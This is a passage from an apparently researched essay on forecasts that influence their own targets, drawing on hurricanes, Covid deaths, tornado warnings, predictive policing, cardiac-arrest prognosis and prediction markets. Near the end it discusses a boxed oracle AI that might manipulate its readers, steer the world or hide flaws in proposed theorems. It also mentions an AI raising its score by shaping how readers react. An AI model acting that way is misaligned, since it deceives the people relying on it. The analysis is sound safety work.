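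Storms are harder to forecast in some seasons than in others, so the Center compares its errors with those of a simple model that uses only the storm's recent movement and the paths of past storms. In 2025, the official error for two-day forecasts was 72 percent smaller than the model's. A forecast of deaths has no such ready-made baseline for how dangerous a storm was, because the natural one would be the number of people who would have died without a warning, which can't be observed.

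Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025 as one of the strongest Atlantic hurricanes on record. Four days earlier, according to ECO Magazine's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season to End with Seasonal Activity Predicted Ranges*, the National Hurricane Center had forecast its track to within about 13 miles. NOAA, which runs the Center, gives a preliminary count of 45 deaths in Jamaica. The track error can be measured by comparing the forecast with the storm's actual path, but nobody can say how many more Jamaicans would have died if the Center had forecast that the storm would miss the island.

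## Forecast lead time and the time people need to respond

A forecast issued three days before a hurricane arrives can still lead people to evacuate the coast. An hour before, most of the people who are going to leave have left, and a new forecast can do little more than prompt the rest to move to an inner room. The number of people on the roads in that last hour still depends on human behavior, but a forecast can hardly change it because people have almost no time to respond.

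The *lead time* of a forecast is the time between issuing it and settling its target. *Response time* is the time people need to receive the forecast, decide and act. A further delay runs from the action to the first change in the target. A target that people can affect is still isolated if

lead time < response time + delay before the action shows in the target

Strictly, both terms on the right should be measured for the fastest person and the fastest action. If one resident in a thousand can act in time, the forecast can still change the target's probabilities slightly, so the target is only nearly isolated. A long lead time does not make a target reflexive unless some action can change the target, and no one could calm a hurricane's winds even with a month's notice.

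### Infections and deaths two weeks ahead

In an epidemic, how soon a forecast can change its target depends on which stage of the illness the target counts. If people change their behavior a week after a forecast, new infections can start to change then. Deaths take much longer to change, because people die some time after they are infected.

For Covid-19, Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, collects estimates of about five days from infection to symptoms and 18 to 20 days from symptoms to death, or about 23 to 25 days in total. Ward, Glaser and colleagues (2022), in *Replacement dynamics and the pathogenesis of the Alpha, Delta and Omicron variants*, used records from England and found that patients with the Delta variant reached hospital 10.4 days after infection on average, and that those who died did so 12.8 days after admission,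 roughly 23 days in total. For the first Omicron variant, the averages were 11.5 and 16.0 days, roughly 28 days in total.

Modelers advising the British government used similar figures during the pandemic. SPI-M-O's *Medium-term projections and model descriptions* (2020) estimates that a change in policy or behavior takes one to two weeks to affect hospital admissions and three to four weeks to affect deaths. It adds that people projected to die in two weeks had probably already caught the virus.

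A few people may die much sooner than the average, so it helps to work out how many. Combining the incubation period with the longest of Wood's estimates gives an average of 26 days from infection to death, with a standard deviation of 12 days. The table applies these figures to an epidemic that was steady until new infections halved a week after the forecast. The delays are assumed to follow a lognormal distribution, as in Wood's work, which makes very short delays rare.

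| Days after the forecast | Share of that day's deaths due to infections after the change, without the halving | Fall in that day's deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 21 | 12% | 6% |
| 28 | 40% | 20% |
| 35 | 65% | 33% |

At a lead time of two weeks, the forecast halves new infections but hardly changes deaths. Its effect on deaths grows with the lead time. In a growing epidemic, the share of deaths affected at each lead time would be somewhat higher, because more of the infections would be recent.

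The delay can also change during an epidemic. *Time-dependent risk of COVID-19 death with overwhelmed health-care capacity* (Hayashi and Nishiura, 2022) estimated the time from diagnosis to death in Tokyo. For patients in their seventies, it averaged between 18 and 23 days until the end of 2021, then fell to about 10 days when Omicron arrived. The English hospital data don't show a similar drop. A forecaster in Tokyo who relied on the old delay would have overestimated how long a response would take to affect deaths.

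The public's behavior has almost no effect on deaths two weeks ahead, but hospitals can affect deaths faster. In Osaka, intensive care units filled up in April 2021. From March to June that year, Covid patients in their seventies were 2.3 times as likely to die there as in Tokyo. Hayashi and Nishiura don't prove what caused this difference, and outbreaks in care homes or missed diagnoses may explain part of it. But if a forecast of many deaths persuaded a city to open more intensive care beds within days, the beds might save people who had already caught the virus.

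### Short horizons in Covid forecasting

*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) applied this reasoning. It collected weekly forecasts of reported cases and deaths from 13 teams between October and December 2020. The teams could forecast up to four weeks ahead, but the evaluation concentrated on the first two, when unforeseen changes in public health measures should have had little effect. Boeken and colleagues cite this approach as an alternative to the conditional Covid forecasts described earlier.

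The project originally intended the four-week limit for deaths and extended it to cases in summer 2020, when infections were low and restrictions hardly changed. By autumn, governments were changing restrictions often, and the organizers decided that case forecasts more than 12 days ahead depended too much on what governments would do next. They removed the longer forecasts from the default view of their website. The forecasts could have affected the case numbers they predicted, because German legislators used the weekly case rate as their main criterion for tightening or relaxing restrictions.

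If people take a week to react and new infections take about five more days to cause symptoms, roughly twelve days pass before testing and reporting add further delay. That is close to the two-week limit for case forecasts. A government that closed bars overnight could affect the count sooner, so the limit reduced the influence of new measures on cases without ruling it out.

In the first ten weeks, several models forecast deaths up to three or four weeks ahead better than a baseline that repeated the previous week's number. For cases, almost none meaningfully beat the baseline beyond one or two weeks. A follow-up paper, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022), pooled these results with those from early 2021. The teams' combined forecast remained reliable for deaths four weeks ahead. For cases four weeks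 ahead, the range meant to contain the actual number 95 percent of the time did so in only 13 of 19 weeks in Germany and 10 of 19 in Poland.

This pattern fits the rule, but it does not show that the forecasts influenced the number of cases. New restrictions would have made the forecasts less accurate even if no official had read them, and new variants and changes in testing also reduced their accuracy. The case for a short horizon doesn't depend on separating these causes, because if no new restriction can affect the target in time, neither can one prompted by the forecast.

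A target can be hard to predict even when it is isolated from the forecast's influence. In December 2020, most models badly underestimated COVID-19 deaths in Germany, although most of the people who died had caught the virus weeks before. Bracher and colleagues suggest that the models missed a rise in infections among the oldest people because most models did not account for age.

### Fifteen minutes before a tornado

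Tornado warnings give people minutes instead of weeks to respond. *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2008) covers tornadoes in the contiguous United States between 1986 and 2002, more than 18,000 of them according to Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*. Warnings reduced expected injuries by about 32 percent on average, and by over 40 percent at some lead times. Deaths fell as lead times increased to about 15 minutes, but with longer lead times more people died than with no warning.

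The result for long lead times is fragile because it depends on five of the roughly 300 tornadoes that killed anyone. Simmons told Live Science that the largest storms stay on the ground longest and are the easiest to detect, so they almost always get the longest warnings. Long warnings could therefore be correlated with more deaths even if they caused none of them. The way US forecasters measure lead time may strengthen the correlation. IDA, a research organization, points out that the reported average rises when a tornado lasts longer, even if the first warning comes no earlier.

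Long warnings might still do some harm, perhaps because some people use the time to try to outrun the storm by car. Simmons mentioned recent tornadoes in Oklahoma and Missouri in which eight of the 23 people who died were in cars, though he did not know whether they had been fleeing. Black and Ashley (2011) note in *The Relationship between Tornadic and Nontornadic Convective Wind Fatalities and Warnings* that people may also decide a warning was a false alarm if no tornado follows soon. Simmons and Sutter had no information about how people died, so they could not test either explanation.

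How quickly people can respond depends partly on how the warning reaches them. Black and Ashley cite an estimate from 2000 that automatic telephone calls and special alert radios can each reach about 90 percent of people within 10 minutes, compared with 40 percent for sirens and 10 percent for television and other media. A forecast with a lead time of 10 minutes could therefore change the number of injuries much more in one town than in another, depending on how each sends warnings. Sleeping people take longer to reach, and *Revisiting U.S. Nocturnal Tornado Vulnerability and Its Influence on Tornado Impacts* finds that tornadoes at night remain a major obstacle to reducing casualties, despite better detection and warnings.

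Response time can also depend on lead time. In the Swiss experiment with wind warnings, Weyrich and colleagues found that people reacted more strongly when the wind was due sooner. People given twice the lead time may therefore get less than twice as much done.

When a tornado is forecast 15 minutes ahead, nobody has time to rebuild a roof, but a family can reach its basement in one minute. The forecast can therefore change the number of injuries, while the number of houses destroyed is isolated from it.

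### Choosing when to publish

Forecasters can shorten the lead time by publishing later. An exit poll, a survey of people leaving polling stations, may suggest by mid-afternoon who will win. If a broadcaster announces this before voting ends, some people who have not voted may decide not to bother, while others may hurry out to vote for the candidate who is behind. If the broadcaster waits until voting ends, the forecast cannot change any votes, but viewers still learn the likely result hours before officials finish counting.

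The relevant lead time starts when the first person who can affect the target sees the forecast, which may be before publication. If a journalist leaks an election-day poll to a party at four o'clock, the party can telephone its supporters, so the poll can change turnout before the public sees it.

An embargo is harder to arrange in a country that spans several time zones. When polls close on the mainland, voters on an island six hours behind may still be at work. Announcing the exit poll then can affect turnout on the island, though it is too late to affect the mainland vote. Either broadcasters have to wait six hours or the islanders have to vote earlier. France's territories in the Americas vote on Saturday, a day before the mainland.

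The embargo also protects only the vote. Traders can react as soon as the broadcaster announces the poll, so the poll can still affect the next morning's share prices.

### Forecasts in a series

A short lead time can prevent a forecast from affecting its own target, but not from affecting the targets of later forecasts. For example, a health agency might announce every week the chance that next week's cases will exceed some threshold. If officials take three weeks to react to an alarming forecast, their reaction comes too late to affect that forecast's target.

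An agency that honestly announced 50 percent for ten weeks would expect a total Brier penalty of 2.5. If it instead announced 100 percent in the first week, officials might respond with lasting restrictions that reduced the chance to 10 percent from the fourth week onward. The expected penalty for the false forecast would be 0.5 instead of 0.25. The agency could then honestly announce 50 percent for the next two weeks, with an expected penalty of 0.25 each week, and 10 percent for the last seven, with an expected penalty of 0.09 each week, for an expected total of 1.63.

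The agency gains by lying in the first week, even though the target is isolated every week. To detect this incentive, the test for isolation has to compare whole series of forecasts instead of single ones, and it has to cover the whole period that the total score covers.

Earlier forecasts can also change how people respond to later ones. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings were false alarms. Black and Ashley report that a one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 13 to 32 percent. The likely explanation is that people stop trusting warnings, but Simmons and Sutter measured casualties and have no direct evidence about trust. If that explanation is right, a warning with a lead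 time of 15 minutes can affect the death toll of a tornado years later.

### Acting before the forecast

People sometimes act before a forecast appears because they expect it. Shoppers may clear the shelves on Monday if they think the weather service will issue a storm warning on Tuesday. Tuesday's forecast can't change Monday's sales, so those sales are isolated from it. But the shoppers are responding to the service's habit of warning of such storms, and if that habit changed, sales on the days before later forecasts would eventually change too. As with a series, the test then has to compare ways of choosing forecasts instead of individual forecasts.

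Anticipation also makes it hard to say when a response begins. Wood worked backward from British death records and concluded that fatal infections were already falling before the first full lockdown began on March 24, 2020. Milder measures introduced earlier may explain the decline. Someone who assumed the response began with the lockdown would have expected deaths to start falling later than they did.

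Two Polish teams in the follow-up by Bracher and colleagues correctly predicted that cases would peak around the start of April 2021, while most other models predicted a continued rise. They said afterward that they had expected the government to tighten restrictions, as it did on March 27, and had also allowed for possible seasonal effects. Their success shows that people can sometimes forecast a policy response, but it does not make the number of cases isolated from the forecasts. If a forecast of falling cases had persuaded the government to wait, cases might have kept rising.

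### When software responds

A program can read a forecast and act on it within milliseconds. If the forecast is of a share's price one second from now, people can't place an order in time to affect that price, but a trading program can. For such a target, a short lead time prevents the forecast from changing the outcome only if no program receives the forecast.

A slow biological or physical process protects a target from the forecast's influence better than slow readers do. Faster software shortens the time people take to respond, but not necessarily the delay before their response affects the target. It can't make wheat ripen sooner or shorten the course of an infection. In the epidemic example, if new infections halved on the day of the forecast instead of a week later, deaths two weeks ahead would fall by about 6 percent instead of 0.1 percent. But deaths one week ahead would be affected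 as little as deaths two weeks ahead were when people took a week to react.

### Time to prepare without time to prevent

Shortening a forecast's lead time can isolate the target from the forecast, but then nobody can use the forecast to change that target. For example, a tornado warning that comes too late for anyone to reach a basement can't reduce the number of injuries.

People can still use a forecast to prepare for something they can't change. A hospital that needs three days to find extra staff can use a forecast of Covid admissions five days ahead. By SPI-M-O's estimate, five days is too short for a change in public behavior to affect how many patients arrive. A forecast can be both isolated and useful whenever preparing for the target takes less time than changing it. The hospital could still affect admissions by turning away milder cases, so the number of people who become ill enough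 to need a bed is a safer target than the number admitted.

This compromise is harder when forecasting deaths, because the main reason to prepare is to prevent them. Some planning, such as making space in a mortuary, doesn't affect the toll. But if a forecast arrives early enough for people to save lives, their response can lower the toll and make the forecast wrong.

The usual lead time for tornado warnings in the United States is now about 15 minutes, according to *Tornado-forecast system can increase warning lead times, study finds* (Lynch, 2026), a report on University of Kansas research. An experimental system called Warn-on-Forecast could allow warnings well before a tornado forms. The US National Severe Storms Laboratory describes researchers using it in the hours before a tornado killed five people in Greenfield, Iowa, in May 2024. Fifteen minutes is too short for a nursing home to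 move its residents across town, but an hour or two might be enough. The number of people in the building when the tornado arrives would then depend on the forecast.

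## When the target is a record or a proxy

People may be able to change the record of a quantity even when they have no time to change the quantity itself. In the United States, surveyors rate a tornado's strength from the damage it leaves. A forecast of a violent tornado can't strengthen the wind, but it might lead surveyors to search longer for the worst-damaged house and publish a higher rating. A forecaster scored against that rating would then benefit from exaggerating the forecast.

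The variables form a chain:

- quantity → measurement → record → score

In this example, the quantity is the wind, the measurement is the damage that surveyors find, and the record is the rating they publish. A forecast can affect the record by changing the quantity itself, how hard people look, or how they classify what they find. The rating can therefore be a reflexive target even though the forecast does not change the wind.

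The rating is a *proxy* for the wind, meaning that people use it in place of a quantity they can't easily observe. A grader's mark is a proxy for the correctness of a mathematical answer, and some insurance contracts use wind speed as a proxy for damage. A proxy can be inaccurate without being reflexive. A thermometer that always reads one degree too high gives the wrong temperature, but the error is the same whatever anyone forecasts.

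A bank's forecast that a customer will default can affect either the chance of default or the data the bank collects. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes how a bank that expects a default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. If the bank refuses the loan instead, nobody finds out whether the customer would have repaid, and the bank's later data include only people it approved.

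### Crimes that patrols discover

Police departments use *predictive policing* programs to forecast where crime will occur and decide where to send patrols. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, distinguish *discovered* incidents, which patrols observe, from *reported* incidents, which residents bring to the police. Their simplest model has two areas, one officer and only discovered incidents:

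1. Each day, the program sends the officer to one area at random, with probabilities proportional to the number of incidents on record there.
2. If the officer sees a crime, the officer adds it to the record. Nobody records anything in the other area.
3. The program uses the new record to choose the next day's area.

Suppose the two areas have equal crime rates, but 60 percent of the past records come from the first. The officer goes there 60 percent of the time, so on average 60 percent of the new records come from there too. The program's estimates don't converge to the true, equal rates. The split they settle on depends on the starting records and on chance.

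Now suppose a visit has a 10 percent chance of revealing a crime in the first area and an 11 percent chance in the second. The second area has about 52 percent of the crime, so it should get about 52 percent of the patrols. But once it has 60 percent of the records, it supplies 62 percent of the new ones, and its share keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that the program eventually sends nearly every patrol there. Grading the program on discovered crimes would not reveal the mistake, because nearly all discovered crimes would be in the second area.

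They also simulated the process with estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California. Of the two districts with the most past incidents, one should have received 57 percent of the patrols and the other 43 percent, but the model sent all of them to the first.

PredPol, one of the best-known programs of this kind, borrowed its method from the study of earthquake aftershocks. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate of crime nearby. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays the explanation that the method suits earthquakes better because there are seismographs everywhere to detect them, while patrols detect crimes only where they go.

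Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discovered incidents before they reach the program. If patrols visit an area 90 percent of the time, the police discard 90 percent of the incidents they discover there and 10 percent of those they discover in the other area. In the model, the program then learns the true rates. The correction works only if patrols keep visiting both areas and are equally good at finding crime in each.

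### Crimes that residents report

Reports from residents weaken the feedback because people can call the police from either area, wherever the officer is. In the example with rates of 10 and 11 percent, suppose the program gives discovered and reported incidents equal weight, and residents report crimes in proportion to the true rates. Under the formula from Ensign and colleagues, 53.6 percent of patrols then go to the second area, close to the correct 52.4 percent. If the program used only reports, the share would be exactly right.

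Companies that sell these programs have defended them on similar grounds. PredPol said that it used neither arrests nor drug offenses, according to Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. The public does report most recorded crime. Victims and witnesses make about 80 percent of crime reports, and police at the scene about 6 percent, according to estimates given in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024).

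But reports are an inaccurate proxy for crime. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey in which about 10,000 residents said whether they had been victims and whether they had told the police. Programs that learned only from victims' reports missed some high-crime districts where victims seldom reported, and pointed to districts with less crime but more reporting. The forecasts would be just as wrong if nobody read them, so this error does not come from feedback.

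Reports can also depend partly on the forecast. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research finding that people are more willing to report crimes when they see the police as just and legitimate. A forecast that leads to many more patrols in a neighborhood could improve or worsen residents' opinion of the police.

Patrols may also change the amount of crime itself by deterring it. Akpinar and colleagues describe two randomized trials. One in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that patrols in predicted places reduced crime, while one in Pittsburgh reported a 34 percent drop in serious violence in places where crime had temporarily flared up. So a forecast that directs patrols may raise recorded crime through discovery and lower it through deterrence.

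More recent simulations suggest that the feedback is less regular than the two-area model implies. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) used real crime records to simulate 300 days of policing in Baltimore under eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported any crimes. PredPol's method detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. But in all eight, the match between each neighborhood's share of patrols and its share of crime grew more uneven over time. The same happened in six settings when police used ordinary maps of the past month's crimes, so the problem is not limited to sophisticated programs.

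Patrols tended to shift toward mostly Black neighborhoods when PredPol's method used only aggravated assaults, but toward mostly White ones in most settings when it used all crimes. The simulation treats the police database as a complete list of crimes and assumes that patrols deter no crime, so it is better evidence about how the programs behave than about what happened in Baltimore.

A survey like Bogotá's provides a safer record because interviewers choose people at random instead of following patrols. Its results could still change if patrols deterred crime, but not because of where officers looked. Such surveys lack local detail, however. The US national survey covers about 95,000 households but provides rates only for the country and for urban, suburban and rural areas, which are too broad for deciding which streets to patrol. As another check, *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying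 Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas, which can flag suspicious records but cannot count the missing crimes.

### Forecasts of death after cardiac arrest

The main danger in policing is that a forecast changes where police look for crime, whereas a forecast in intensive care can change the outcome itself, even if hospitals record it perfectly.

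When doctors restart a patient's heart after a cardiac arrest, the patient may stay in a coma because the brain went without oxygen. A forecast of poor recovery may lead doctors to withdraw life support. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* covers 69 patients whose doctors made this decision because of such a forecast between 2022 and 2026. Sixty-eight died in the hospital, so the forecasts were almost perfect when judged by survival. But they would have looked nearly as good even if some of those patients could have recovered with continued life support.

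Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 comatose patients at one center. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four specialists from a group of 38 reviewed each death and separately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left the hospital alive if life support had continued.

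| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one specialist gave this chance | All specialists gave this chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (64%) | 227 patients (16%) |
| 5% or more | 443 patients (31%) | 70 patients (5%) |
| 10% or more | 203 patients (14%) | 18 patients (1%) |

The 64 percent figure depends on a low threshold and on the most hopeful specialist in each group. The specialists also knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. Still, they often disagreed about patients whose deaths would ordinarily be taken to confirm a poor prognosis.

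The timing of withdrawals adds to the concern. Half of the withdrawals for neurological reasons happened within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, but a quarter of the patients who regained consciousness and survived took more than 91 hours to wake.

A more direct test is to follow patients who stay on life support. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients in eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days, excluding anyone whose doctors withdrew life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had recovered well, meaning they had at most a moderate disability.

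The tests covered eye reflexes, the brain's electrical activity, its response to nerve stimulation, and a protein that damaged nerve cells release into the blood. In the first week, the reflex test wrongly predicted a poor outcome for five of the 29 tested patients who later recovered well. By the end of the second week, it was wrong for only one of 33. Of the 16 patients who had at least two bad results by then, none recovered well. Studies in South Korea and Italy, where doctors rarely or never withdrew life support, also found that no patients recovered well when two tests predicted a poor outcome.

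Self-fulfilling forecasts therefore probably don't explain why these tests are reliable when two of them agree late in the second week. But with no recoveries among only 16 patients, the true recovery rate could plausibly be as high as about 17 percent. Doctors and families also saw the results, which could have influenced later care. Fewer than a quarter of the patients who did badly had two bad results, so the finding offers little support for withdrawing treatment early or because of one test.

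### Brain injury as a target

Researchers can also replace survival with a target that treatment decisions affect less. *Duration of resuscitation, regain of consciousness and histopathological severity of hypoxic-ischemic encephalopathy* uses the damage that pathologists find in brain tissue at autopsy, partly because survival and the usual clinical scores can't show whether a patient died of brain injury or of another complication.

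The choice of target can change the conclusion. Preuß, Multmeier and colleagues (2024) found in *Survival, but not the severity of hypoxic–ischemic encephalopathy* that patients with higher blood pressure after cardiac arrest were more likely to survive, but found no link between blood pressure and the severity of brain injury.

A doctor's forecast cannot change brain injury that has already occurred, but it could still affect the final amount of injury. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* explains that the injury develops over hours and days, while doctors are still choosing treatments.

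Autopsies add a selection problem. Pathologists examine only patients who die, and forecasts help determine who dies. If optimistic doctors keep more of the mildly injured patients alive, the average injury found at autopsy rises, even though no one's injury is worse. This is the collider problem from the evacuation example. Researchers can avoid it by measuring every patient at a fixed time, for example with a scan on the third day. But a family usually wants to know whether the patient will wake up, and a scan is only a proxy for that.

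Clinical trials use a partial safeguard. In the trial protocol *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, an outside physician who doesn't know which treatment the patient received makes the forecast and gives no advice about withdrawing life support. Blinding the physician keeps opinions about the treatment out of the forecast, but the patient's own doctors can still act on the forecast.

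### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A program that learns from hospital records can turn one harmful decision into a lasting policy. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital might use it only for patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10 percent. If the program puts patients with stem-cell transplants below that line, they go without the machine and more of them die. If the machine later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital will not find out, because it no longer uses the machine on them.

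*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This method has the same weakness as the similar correction for police records. If no patient with a bad prediction ever receives treatment, the program has no unaffected outcomes to learn from.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that standard measures of accuracy can miss this kind of harm. In their example, a hospital has been giving radiotherapy to every patient with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it decides to keep the therapy for patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumors. Unfortunately, fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy.

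Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumors, and 60 percent of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of the patients with fast-growing tumors, 40 percent survive with treatment and 20 percent without. From the old records, the program correctly predicts 60 percent survival for the slow-growing tumors and 40 percent for the fast-growing ones. When the hospital stops treating fast-growing tumors, overall survival falls from 50 to 40 percent.

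Hospitals often judge such programs by *discrimination*, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example, discrimination rises from 60 to 71 percent. The program looks better because the patients with poor predictions now do even worse.

Conversely, if doctors start giving a preventive drug to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, those people may end up with nearly the same risk as everyone else. The model then becomes worse at distinguishing people who will have a heart attack from those who won't because the program is helping, and a hospital that dropped the program for that reason would harm its patients.

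Checking calibration would reveal the problem in the radiotherapy example, because the program predicts 40 percent survival for a group in which only 20 percent now survive. But good calibration doesn't show that a program benefits patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple case with two groups of patients, that a program calibrated before and after its introduction has changed no outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only where treatment makes no difference.

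Retraining the program on the new records can hide the harm again. The retrained program will predict 20 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, the hospital will keep refusing them treatment, and 20 percent will survive. The program will then be calibrated and performatively stable, but these patients will still be worse off than before the hospital used it.

For this reason, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend judging a program by what happens to patients. The best test is a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the program and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They also suggest predicting the outcome under each possible treatment, a form of conditional forecast. A hospital that knew the survival rates with and without radiotherapy would have seen which patients to treat.

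### Contracts that a trader can settle

Unlike doctors, traders in a prediction market can have a direct financial reason to make a forecast come true, by changing either the outcome or its record. In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by taking a few seconds to read out a list of words, including "blockchain" and "staking". People had bet on whether anyone would say those words during the call, so reading them out settled the bets. Armstrong said he had been following the market.

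No trader can warm a city, but if a single thermometer settles a contract on the city's highest temperature, a trader can change the result by warming the air around that thermometer. Using more thermometers helps. Heating one of ten by 5°C raises their average by half a degree, which may still be enough to cross a threshold. The median, the middle of the ten readings, would usually move much less.

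The US Commodity Exchange Act addresses this weakness by allowing regulated exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission enforces the rule, but an exchange can usually list a new contract by certifying that the contract complies. Applying the rule, like testing for isolation, means checking whether somebody can move the outcome or the record that settles the contract.

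What counts as "readily" also depends on cost. A trader who buys 50,000 contracts at 20 cents each gains $40,000 by making the event happen, if each contract then pays a dollar. That could make it worth tampering with a thermometer, but probably not with a national census. The possible gain grows with the amount a trader can bet, so the same thermometer might be secure enough for a small market but not for a large one.

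The rule is narrower than isolation because it covers only deliberate interference. Suppose traders bet on how many deaths medical examiners will attribute to a hurricane. Falsifying the count would be difficult, so the contract might satisfy the rule. But the market price is also a public forecast, so a high price could lower the count by prompting people to evacuate, without any manipulation. The rule is also aimed at people who profit from trades, so it would not cover an AI system that never trades but earns a better accuracy score when people who read its forecasts react in a certain way.

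A market can be unfair even when forecasts cannot affect the outcome. Suppose a politician recorded a speech yesterday for broadcast tomorrow, and the broadcaster will not edit it. No forecast can change the words, but a sound engineer who has heard the recording can bet on them and win.

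## Mathematical truths and settled facts as targets

The politician's recorded speech is isolated only because forecasts of it come too late. No forecast, even one made early, can change a mathematical truth, because whether a theorem follows from its *axioms*, the assumptions mathematicians start from, doesn't depend on the date or on what anyone does.

Other isolated targets depend on limits that new technology might one day overcome. A hurricane's track is isolated because nobody can steer a hurricane, and Covid deaths two weeks ahead are nearly isolated because the infection usually takes longer than that to kill. But no technology could make 91 a prime number, since it is 7 times 13.

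### What can still go wrong

People still have to find out the facts, and some facts are easier to find out than others. A digit of pi is probably the safest target. The trillionth digit after the decimal point has one value, a computer can find it in a predictable number of steps, and a second computer can check it with a different formula. Little can go wrong beyond a programming error or a hardware fault.

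Theorems come next, because a search for a proof may never end. Yedidia and Aaronson, in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, describe a simple imaginary computer with 7,910 internal states. It presumably runs forever, but nobody can prove this from the standard axioms of set theory, provided those axioms are consistent. Whether the machine stops is an isolated target, but a forecast that it never stops may never be scored.

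Earlier measurements of a constant of nature can influence the values physicists publish later, but they don't change the constant itself. In a 1974 speech, the physicist Richard Feynman said that after Robert Millikan published a slightly low figure for the charge of the electron, later figures rose gradually toward the right value instead of jumping to it. Feynman thought this happened because physicists looked for a mistake when their result was well above Millikan's, and looked less hard when it was close to his.

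A molecule's structure is harder to specify, because a large molecule can change shape with temperature, acidity or whatever is attached to it. Scientists also sometimes use a predicted structure to interpret their X-ray data, so an error in the prediction can carry over into the structure they publish.

Past events come last because nobody can repeat them, whereas physicists can measure the electron again. If an AI announces that an inquiry will find a minister guilty of taking a bribe at last year's cabinet meeting, the announcement can't change what the minister did, but it may prompt the minister to shred the minutes, which could change what the inquiry finds.

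### An oracle that only proves theorems

Mathematics therefore looks like a natural place to use an oracle AI. A thought experiment called the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle considers an extreme version of this idea. It is a dialogue in which Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways it could do harm. (Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is a short list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics.)

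Alice first proposes sealing the AI in a chamber on the Moon with a radio link, and Bob objects that it could manipulate the people who read its messages. She then limits it to a few bits, or yes-or-no choices, and suggests asking which of two policies would be better for the world. Bob replies that nobody could trust the answer, since the AI might be steering the world toward a future that suits a hostile AI. Alice's final design works like this:

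1. People choose a theorem in advance.
2. The AI writes what it presents as a proof from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms.
3. A simple program checks the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not.
4. Thermite destroys the checker, so nobody ever reads the proof.

Bob accepts that this might be safe, but thinks it is now useless. Alice answers that the AI could advance mathematics further than humans could in two hundred years. Bob, who works on the theory of building safe AI, replies that researchers in his field hardly ever have an exact theorem to prove. He says most of their work is thinking up the theorems, so the AI might put them a month ahead. When Alice suggests that the AI could also propose theorems, Bob objects that it could then hide a dangerous flaw in the framework it recommends.

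Bob's complaint is stronger for his own field than for software engineering, because many practical questions about programs are also questions about proofs. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* explains how to find out whether a program stops by asking a provability oracle whether the axioms of ordinary arithmetic can prove that it does. The program stops if they can and runs forever if they can't, because every program that stops has a proof that lists its steps.

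No real machine can answer every such question. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, point out that a proof is a finite object anyone can check, but there is not always a comparable object to show that a statement has no proof. They show that an AI that answers "no" after a limited number of failed candidate proofs will be wrong about infinitely many provable statements, however good its guesses are. An output of 0 from Alice's machine therefore means only that the AI did not supply a valid proof.

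A machine that can only give reliable "yes" answers can still help engineers. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a system that translates working cryptographic code into Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs. AI programs then prove that the code meets its mathematical specification. In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), AI agents produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three software projects and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. But those agents also wrote the specifications, which is close to the freedom that Bob refused to give Alice's oracle.

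### The Riemann hypothesis as a test of the thought experiment

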